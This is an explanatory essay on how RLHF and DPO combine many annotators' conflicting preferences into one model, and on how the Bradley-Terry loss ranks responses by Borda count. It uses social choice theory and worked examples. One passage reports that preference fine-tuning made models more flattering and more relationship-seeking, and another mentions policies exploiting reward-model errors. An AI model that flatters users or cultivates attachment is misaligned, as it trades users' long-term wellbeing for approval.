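# Fitting one AI model to many people's preferences, and the fairness of the objective

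## How one model is fitted to many people's preferences

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's judgements of outputs instead of on a list of correct answers. Chatbot developers rely on it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone, tact, and level of detail. They pool judgements from many people and train one model on them. But people disagree, and one model has one pattern of behaviour, so some step has to settle whose preferences prevail. The usual procedure does this with a statistical step that looks like a technical detail.

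A model of this kind is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. A loss function measures the mismatch between the model's outputs and the training data as a single number, and the training algorithm changes the parameters in many small steps to lower that number. Everyone who uses the model shares the same parameters, so if two people want different responses to the same question, no setting of the parameters satisfies both. The loss function determines which compromise counts as the best fit.

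The data are mostly pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator (a person whose judgements serve as training data) picks the better of two responses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Each choice took three to five seconds, and about an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to specify by formula but easy to recognise. In some domains, people also found comparing two clips easier than scoring them.

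### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that became standard for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that the team used to fine-tune GPT-3. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score, and then trained the language model to produce responses with high scores.

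A reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. To get from comparisons to scores, it needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, under which response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Chess ratings work in the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

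Fitting the reward model then means finding the parameters $\theta$ under which the recorded choices were most probable. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns this into a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose, and $y^-$ is the one the annotator rejected. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences.

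Suppose that 100 people compare the same two responses, and 60 prefer $a$ while 40 prefer $b$. With only this pair to fit, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$ equals 0.6, which means $a$ scores 0.41 higher than $b$. At that point, each comparison favoring $b$ contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.6 toward a smaller gap, and each comparison favoring $a$ contributes 0.4 toward a larger one, so the two groups' totals balance. The minority's preferences make $a$'s lead smaller than it would otherwise be, but $a$ still has the higher score for everyone, including the 40 people who preferred $b$.

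### From scores to behaviour

The scores do not yet change what the chatbot writes. For that, developers train the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Chasing high scores without restraint works badly, because the reward model has errors and the policy will exploit them, a danger that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for a second term in the objective. For each prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ maximises

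$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty also preserves some variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Reward models have been paired with this penalty since at least *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

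If training reaches the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big).$$

In the earlier example of a 60 to 40 split, response $a$ has a lead of 0.41. If the reference policy was equally likely to give either response, the policy trained at $\lambda = 1$ gives $a$ 60 per cent of the time, matching the split in opinion. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it gives $a$ more than 98 per cent of the time, and so rarely gives the response that 40 people in 100 preferred. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that policy training can magnify differences that looked minor in the reward model. An engineer who lowers $\lambda$ to make a chatbot more helpful is therefore also changing how often it gives the responses a minority prefers, probably without thinking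 of it that way.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same destination without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the optimal policy above and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant, very expensive to compute for a language model. It is the same for every response to a given prompt, however, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

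$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, without reinforcement learning. (Rafailov and colleagues, like much of the field, write $\beta$ for $\lambda$.) In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than the older method at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates DPO's wide adoption to late 2023, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. DPO uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry assumption as the older method, and the scores are still implicit in the policy, so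 it changes little about whose preferences prevail.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Preference training covers style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, so it includes much of what reasonable people disagree about.

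### Disagreement as noise

The Bradley-Terry model makes good sense for a single person. Let $u(a)$ be the utility of response $a$, or how good it is for that person, on a scale that reflects intensity as well as order. People are not perfectly consistent, so in this model the person picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta\,[u(a)-u(b)])$, where $\beta$ sets how closely their choices follow the utilities. When $\beta$ is large, they almost always pick the better response, and when $\beta = 0$, they pick at random.

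A pooled fit trains one model on everyone's comparisons together, without recording who made them. It treats the whole dataset as if one slightly erratic person had produced it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) state the assumption that there is one true reward function and that people's preferences reflect it with some noise. In early work, Christiano and colleagues built this idea into the algorithm by allowing for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, which they explained as the rate at which raters make mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists, among the method's unstated premises, that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

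The premise is sometimes reasonable. If the question is which of two summaries gets the dates right, dissenters are mostly wrong, and pooling the judgments cancels their errors. Ouyang and colleagues also have some evidence that their contractors shared a standard. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.4 per cent for the people whose data they had seen, so the results depended little on exactly who had done the labelling. But OpenAI had selected these people partly for their agreement with its own researchers, and most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, so the test gives little evidence of whether people outside the team share its standard.

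The premise fails when people have different values or needs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate this with an invented company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families. When asked which responses are helpful, they tend not to choose those about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on this feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college. None of the customers made an error, so collecting more comparisons from them would only measure the majority's preferences more precisely. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information, such as family income in this example, that affects people's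 answers but is not an input to the reward model. They also proved that, when there is hidden context, training with the standard loss ranks responses as a voting rule called the Borda count would.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when people must choose one of two responses, anonymous comparisons cannot show which kind of disagreement the data contains. Suppose the answers for a pair split evenly. Everyone may be wavering, with each person picking either response half the time. Half the population might instead firmly prefer $a$ and the other half $b$. Or everyone might think the two responses equally good, or refuse to compare them, and choose at random because an answer is required. All three populations produce identical data, but it makes sense to average out the wavering and to consider different responses for the two firm camps.

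Asking the same person twice helps. Waverers contradict themselves half the time, whereas members of a firm camp never do. Score a choice of $a$ as $+1$ and of $b$ as $-1$, and let $\tau$ be the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \tau/2,$$

so the gap between the two rates measures exactly the disagreement that is stable. To detect the indifferent population one must also let people abstain. The proof assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on the first once their preferences are fixed. That is a demanding condition, since someone who remembers their earlier answer and repeats it for consistency's sake will look more convinced than they are. The team tested the method only on synthetic data.

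Most datasets could not support such a check anyway, because the information needed to separate noise from disagreement tends to be lost before training starts. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. When their contractors did judge the same pair, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time. If every pair were equally contested, roughly one judgement in six would be in the minority, and it is unknown whether those judgements were mistakes or real disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports a search for public datasets in which several identifiable people judged the same items. Of two well-known collections, PRISM assigns a single participant to each conversation, and HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores.

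Ouyang and colleagues conceded that nobody can train a system to match everyone's preferences at once, and that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target where people disagree.

### Choosing for a group

If the disagreement is real, fitting the model amounts to making a collective decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many individuals' preferences into one choice or ranking. Its modern form began with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required that the group rank $a$ above $b$ whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of $a$ against $b$ depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails. Every other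 rule fails at least one requirement, and different rules fail different ones. Conitzer and colleagues describe an election with 23 voters and three candidates in which the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and a method called ranked pairs each elect a different candidate from the same ballots. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, concludes from such cases that choosing a rule is itself a value judgement.

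Rankings leave out how much people care. A welfare objective is a formula that instead combines the utilities of all people or groups into one number, which the designer tries to make as large as possible. The most familiar one takes the average, and others give extra weight to balance between groups or to whoever is worst off. All of them need more information than a single comparison provides, since a person who slightly prefers $a$ and a person who desperately needs it may both choose $a$.

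The following small example compares these approaches on the same numbers. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The population has three groups, and everyone within a group has the same utilities.

| Group | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

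Group 1 ranks the responses A, B, C; group 2 ranks them B, C, A; and group 3 ranks them C, B, A. The table assumes that 0.5 stands for the same amount of benefit in every row, which is a strong assumption because there is no agreed way to compare one person's benefit with another's. The value of $\beta$ determines how reliably the comparisons reveal the utilities. A member of group 1 picks A over B 57 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 10. A developer with a pooled dataset would see only choices between A and B, B and C, and A and C, and not the groups, their sizes or the utilities. Even a developer who knew every number in the table would still have to choose an objective, and which response is best depends on that choice.

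## Deciding whose preferences are collected and how much each counts

An election has rules about who may vote and how many votes each person casts. Preference datasets rarely come with such rules, but the loss function gives every person a weight all the same. Suppose group $g$ supplies $n_g$ of the $N$ comparisons in a pooled dataset, and let $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on that group's comparisons alone. Sorting the terms of the pooled loss by group gives

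$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta) \;=\; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_g(\theta).$$

Dividing by $N$ does not change which parameters fit best, so a group's weight is its share of the comparisons. The same is true of individuals, so someone who answers a thousand questions has as much weight as a thousand people who answer one each, and people who were not asked have no weight.

In the earlier case of 100 people, 60 prefer response $a$. If each of those 60 answers once and each of the other 40 answers three times, the data contain 60 choices of $a$ and 120 of $b$. The fitted model then scores $b$ 0.69 higher than $a$, though most people prefer $a$.

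Real datasets have been at least this lopsided. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by searching the web, reports that 5 of its 56 contractors provided about half the data. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 per cent of the data when the team chose its regular workers. The team chose them from this group, mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. It also recorded how strongly workers preferred one response, but used this only to drop the weakest preferences, and weighted the remaining comparisons equally.

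Small details of the loss also affect how much each annotator counts. A ranking of nine responses yields six times as many comparisons as a ranking of four, so an annotator given nine could have six times the weight on that task. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with the roughly 40 contractors described earlier, the loss for each ranking is divided by its number of pairs, so the two rankings count equally.

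Equal numbers of comparisons do not guarantee equal weight on every subject. Voters in an election all choose among the same candidates, but Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that each annotator sees only a few responses, with no guarantee about who judges which. Annotators who write their own prompts also choose which subjects they influence. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found that older participants talked to chatbots about elections and travel more than younger ones did. Even if a dataset had equal numbers of comparisons from both age groups, most of the judgements on those two subjects could come from older people.

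In the three-group example, suppose the groups supply 40, 20 and 40 per cent of the comparisons, although they make up 55, 25 and 20 per cent of the population. This happens if a typical member of group 3 answers 2.75 times as many questions as a typical member of group 1. Even a developer who knew all the utilities and wanted the highest average would then reach a different result by taking the data for the population:

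| Weights on groups 1, 2 and 3 | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares (55, 25, 20) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | B |
| Data shares (40, 20, 40) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 | C |
| Equal weight per group | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 | B |

If groups 1 and 2 keep their relative sizes, C overtakes B once group 3 supplies more than about 34 per cent of the data.

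### Whom to ask

A product's own users judge answers to questions they really have, and they live with the results. But the user base depends on what the product already does well. People it serves badly tend to leave, and those who do are missing from the next round of data. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, warn of such a loop when developers tune models on feedback from a narrow, tech-savvy group. They make a similar complaint about Chatbot Arena, a public site where anonymous visitors vote between two models, because its voters select themselves. (All three work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid study participants.) Kirk and colleagues have some evidence that it matters who votes. They applied one scoring method to Chatbot Arena's votes and to their own participants' ratings, and OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with their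 participants. But one group asked more about coding and the other more about controversial topics, so the difference in voters explains at most part of the gap.

Contractors are easier to train, test and supervise, which matters for slow work such as the comparisons for *WebGPT*, which took about ten minutes each. They are also given instructions, so their choices partly reflect the employer's priorities. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and adds that outsiders have few ways to check how a company applies its published rules for its models when collecting data. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a review, counts at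 least 13 papers whose authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing seed examples or judging outputs. Other projects took ratings from social media users without their knowledge.

A national sample includes people who do not use the product, and researchers can use a census to measure how far the sample differs from the country's population. Such a sample suits a government service, which has obligations to every resident, better than a chatbot sold worldwide, because it excludes people in other countries and includes some who would be judging tasks they have never needed.

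Conitzer and colleagues start instead from everyone the system affects. Since it is impossible to ask them all, they suggest choosing a representative subset with the methods used for citizens' assemblies, or letting those affected elect representatives or delegate their say to others. Someone would have to represent small children and animals. This approach can include people who never open a chatbot but are affected by its answers, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter has asked it to summarise. However, no register of affected people exists, and a general-purpose model may affect nearly everyone. Some developers have consulted the public about a model's written rules, but those exercises produce principles rather than preference comparisons.

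The case for collecting preferences from users looks strongest for matters like tone and formatting, which mostly affect the user. It weakens as more of the consequences fall on other people.

### How much each person should count

A developer can change how much each person's preferences count without collecting new data by multiplying each comparison's term in the loss by a number. If that number is always 1, every comparison counts equally. This uses all the information in the data and gives the most precise estimate if everyone shares one standard, but if people disagree, those with more time to make comparisons get more influence. Dividing each person's terms by the number of comparisons that person made gives everyone one vote, the usual rule in politics.

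Giving each group equal weight goes further. It protects small communities, much as some federations give small states extra seats, but the outcome depends on how the developer defines the groups. Splitting group 1 in two by age would raise its combined weight from a third to a half, even if nobody's preferences changed.

One option is to give extra weight to people with more at stake. When the college-application chatbot stops mentioning the Pell Grant, poorer students lose far more than better-off families gain, but comparisons record neither amount. Weighting people by their stake can substitute for this missing information about intensity. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers suggested something close to this: when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, labellers from that group might count more. If the developer already had utilities on a common scale, the extra weight would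 count the stake twice, since a large stake already appears as a large difference in utility. Stakes are also hard to verify, and people have a reason to exaggerate theirs if doing so gives them more influence.

There is a stronger reason to give experts more weight when a question has a correct answer. Anthropic's crowdworkers, whom the team had not expected to check facts closely, often preferred responses with web links that did not work. If annotators err independently and are right with known probabilities $p$, the most accurate way to pool their yes-or-no judgements is to give each annotator a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time then counts about 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60 per cent of the time. This argument does not extend to values. A doctor knows better than a patient whether a dose is dangerous, but not whether the patient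 should accept the risk.

Kirk and colleagues' survey suggests that people agree more about the importance of attributes such as factuality and helpfulness than about whether a model should reflect their own values. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of those attributes between 86 and 89 on average. The average for reflecting their own values was 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

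### Correcting the shares afterwards

If the developer knows each annotator's group and the population's composition, they can correct an unbalanced dataset by reweighting it. Multiplying the weight of each comparison from group $g$ by $s_g/q_g$ restores the population's proportions, where $s_g$ is the group's share of the population and $q_g$ is its share of the data. In the example, the multipliers are 1.375, 1.25 and 0.5, and B again has the highest average, instead of C.

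The price is variance. When comparisons are independent and equally noisy, $N$ reweighted comparisons are only as precise as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\sum_g s_g^2/q_g}$$

ordinary ones. The example loses about 14 per cent of its effective sample. A more extreme case shows the danger. If a group makes up 20 per cent of the population but 2 per cent of the data, each of its comparisons counts tenfold, and 10,000 comparisons are worth about 3,800. If the group's 200 comparisons came from four people, each of those four would carry 5 per cent of the total weight, personal quirks included. A reward model also tends to predict a group's choices less accurately as its share of the data shrinks.

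Reweighting cannot help a group with no data. It also assumes that a group's participants resemble its other members, which is doubtful when the participants are crowdworkers.

Petrova and colleagues show one way to limit the variance. They collected comparisons of 28 chatbots from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom in order to rank the models, not to train one. Their statistical model gives chatbot $i$ a common score $r_i$ plus a deviation $d_{i,g}$ for each age, ethnic and political group. The score for the whole population is

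$$r_i^{\text{pop}} = r_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \sum_{k}\, \sum_{g \in k} s_g\, d_{i,g},$$

where $k$ runs over the three characteristics and $s_g$ is the census share. The method pulls each deviation towards zero unless the data clearly support it. That steadies the estimates for thinly sampled groups, but it also makes a small group look more like everyone else. And because the deviations simply add up, the model cannot represent a preference that only young conservatives share, for instance.

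### Who has supplied the data

The early contractors were few and unrepresentative. OpenAI surveyed those who worked on InstructGPT, and 19 replied. Of these, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and three quarters were under 35. OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive topics.

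For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The team asked each person for six conversations, so no small group of participants dominated the data. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models. The sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the rankings also changed a good deal between random samples of 100 people.

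The team then tested how the choice of participants affects people who are left out. They had randomly drawn panels choose a favourite model, imposed it on everyone in the sample, and measured how well it suited different groups. In the American data, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the full sample. Panels of 100 White participants chose models that suited the population better on average than those chosen by a representative 100, but suited participants who were not White less well. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White panel. People shown the most popular model beside three others picked it 45 per cent of the time, so no model suited a majority.

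*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same responses, so researchers can see where they disagree. Contributors made about 65 comparisons each on average, while the 115 annotators in Anthropic's public dataset made nearly 1,500 each, or 169,352 in total, by Zhang and colleagues' count.

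Their work also showed that better sampling of people is not enough, because annotators can only choose among the responses they see. In a separate survey, 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries chose between responses written to reflect different values: traditional or secular, and centred on security or on self-expression. Each country had substantial numbers of people with every combination of these values, so a quota for each country would not by itself capture the disagreement. All 21 language models the team tested gave English responses that leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional one. Asking it to write all four at once and reflect diverse values raised this to 60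 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models on PRISM's prompts to favour each type of value. With the original responses, the fine-tuned models beat models without fine-tuning about half the time. With the more varied responses, they won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. A language model did the labelling and the judging, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the available responses but does not measure anyone's satisfaction.

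The largest recent study, by Petrova and colleagues, found that preferences divided most sharply by age, which debates about culture and politics tend to overlook. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The study covered only two countries and did not stratify by education or income.

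Broad sampling may also provide much of the benefit of tailoring a model to each person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants, from 52 countries, for blind conversations with four versions of a Llama model. Participants preferred a version fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings to the generic one, and a version that also learned from each person's own ratings did only marginally better than the pooled version. One possible reason is that people with different preferences ask different questions, so a pooled model can learn what suits each kind of question. The experiment did not include a version trained on an equally large but less diverse pool, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from diversity. Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, traits that people rewarded in short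 conversations but that may harm them over time.

The team repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the models much as the real ones did. But they predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, and they differed from one another much less than the real participants did. Simulated answers are therefore a poor substitute for those of people a developer has not asked.

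### Directing a limited budget

Developers may still want machine-generated answers for most comparisons, because human ones cost more. The question is then whom to ask in person. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat this as a choice of welfare objective. A language model first guesses each person's choices from a profile. The developer can replace some guesses with true answers, and each person $i$ has an accuracy $c_i$, equal to one minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for their preferences. The method repeatedly buys the answer with the largest gain in a weighted sum over people. That gain is approximately proportional to

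$$e_{ij} \times w_i \times (c_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the expected error in the guess about person $i$'s choice on prompt $j$, and $w_i$ is a priority the developer sets. At $\rho = 1$ the last factor disappears. At $\rho = -5$, an answer from someone whose accuracy is 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as an equally informative one from someone at 0.87. True errors are unknown before anyone answers, so three larger models estimate them. Ding and colleagues proved that buying answers one at a time in this way maximises the estimated objective exactly.

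They tested the method on collections of synthetic people, with a budget covering 20 per cent of the comparisons. In the African collection, average accuracy rose from 81.9 to 90.4 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent when the comparisons were chosen at random. For the worst-represented tenth of people, it rose from 77.1 to 87.5 per cent. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth gave them more than a third of the budget and improved their accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points, but accuracy fell on average and for the worst-represented tenth. Combining the same weight with $\rho = -5$ cut the chosen group's gain to about 4 points and the fall in average accuracy to 0.2 points or less.

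Most of these differences disappeared once the team trained a model on the labels. In the two collections where the team compared four settings of the priorities, no measure of how well the trained model predicted people's choices varied by more than 0.13 percentage points. The choice of comparisons mattered more. With a fifth of the true answers, the method recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement that a full set would have brought. The priorities probably had little effect on the trained model because they determined only whose labels were accurate, while the training loss still gave every comparison equal weight.

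The evidence from real people is limited. Thirteen raters judged whether responses suited a written profile, not whether they personally liked the responses. The trained model also receives each person's profile along with the prompt, so it can give different people different answers without trading off one person's preferences against another's.

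## How the standard loss settles disagreement

Once a developer has chosen the annotators and their weights, the Bradley-Terry loss turns their comparisons into one ranking of the responses. Where people disagree, that ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point each time a voter places a rival below it. For a response, the Borda score can be written as the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor.

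### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

The proof uses a simplified setting with one prompt, unlimited comparisons, and a reward model that can give each response any score, whatever the scores of the others. Let $D(y)$ be the share of response $y$ among the sampled responses, and suppose the developer draws both members of each pair independently from $D$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of comparisons between $y$ and $z$ that $y$ wins. A response drawn against itself counts as a tie, so $P(y \succ y) = 1/2$. The average loss is then

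$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,\,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

First, differentiate with respect to the score of one response, $r(y)$. Raising that score lowers the loss on the comparisons $y$ wins and increases it on those $y$ loses. Since the derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and $P(y \succ z) + P(z \succ y) = 1$, the two effects combine to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y) \sum_z D(z)\,\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

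Next, set this to zero, as it must be at the minimum:

$$\underbrace{\sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z)}_{\text{Borda score of } y} \;=\; \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The left side is $y$'s actual win rate, and the right side is the win rate the fitted model predicts. So the model matches every response's overall win rate, though it may be wrong about particular pairs.

The right side equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t-r(z))$. This function is the same for every response, and it strictly increases with $t$. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

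The last step works because all responses face the same mix of competitors. If one response mostly met weak competitors, it could win more often without deserving a higher score, like a football team with an easy schedule. The proof also assumes that the loss has a minimum. It has none if a response wins every comparison, because no finite score is best for that response. The usual remedy is to add a small penalty on large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with equal sampling, the loss with this penalty still produces the Borda ranking.

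### A result from chess

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, arrived at the central equation in the 1920s while studying chess. His paper, translated into English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), starts from tournaments in which every player plays every other the same number of times and the number of wins decides the ranking. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* describes the work as far ahead of its time. Little work followed in the field for about 25 years, until 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model now named after them.

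Halpern and colleagues trace the later history of Zermelo's equation. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and others restated it in 1969 and 1983. All of them assumed that each player has a single strength that explains the results. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) came closest to the modern theorem, which holds for any pattern of wins. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to AI training, where a "tournament" consists of choices by people who want different things.

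Sports statisticians already knew that the Bradley-Terry model ranks players in the order of their won-lost records when the schedule is balanced. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) adds that this is the only statistical model of pairwise comparisons in which the number of wins is a sufficient statistic. This means that once the schedule and each player's total wins are known, the individual results give no further information about strength. That property is sensible in chess, where all wins count equally, but when the "players" are responses and the results are people's choices, it means that the fit ignores who preferred what.

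### What Borda rewards

In the three-group example, assume that everyone always picks the response with the higher utility and that the three responses appear equally often. The pairwise results and Borda scores are:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.533 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.583 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.383 |

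B comes first because it beats C by a large margin, even though A is the favourite of 55 per cent of people and the majority winner, since A beats both other responses head to head. If C's fitted score is set to 0, A gets 0.63 and B gets 0.84. The fitted model then predicts that B beats A 55 per cent of the time, whereas in the data A wins 55 per cent of their comparisons. More data would not correct this, because a single score per response cannot match all three pairwise results.

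Policy training enlarges the difference. If the reference policy produces the three responses equally often, the optimal policy at $\lambda = 0.1$ produces B 89 per cent of the time and A 11 per cent. Halpern and colleagues point out that, in general, training multiplies a response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that increases with its Borda score. A high-scoring response may therefore remain rare if the reference policy almost never produced it.

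Borda favours responses that many people rank fairly high over those that a narrower majority ranks first. No group puts B last, whereas 45 per cent of people put A last. This rule suits a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer when the goal is to serve few people badly. Halpern and colleagues also cite the classic criticism that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. A chatbot trained this way might well give a hedged answer instead of one that half its users would love.

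But "broadly acceptable" here refers only to rank. Group 3 ranks B second even though it gets a utility of only 0.1 from B, close to the 0 it gets from A. The Borda count gives B as many points for that second place as for its second place in group 1, which gets a utility of 0.7 from B.

### What it ignores

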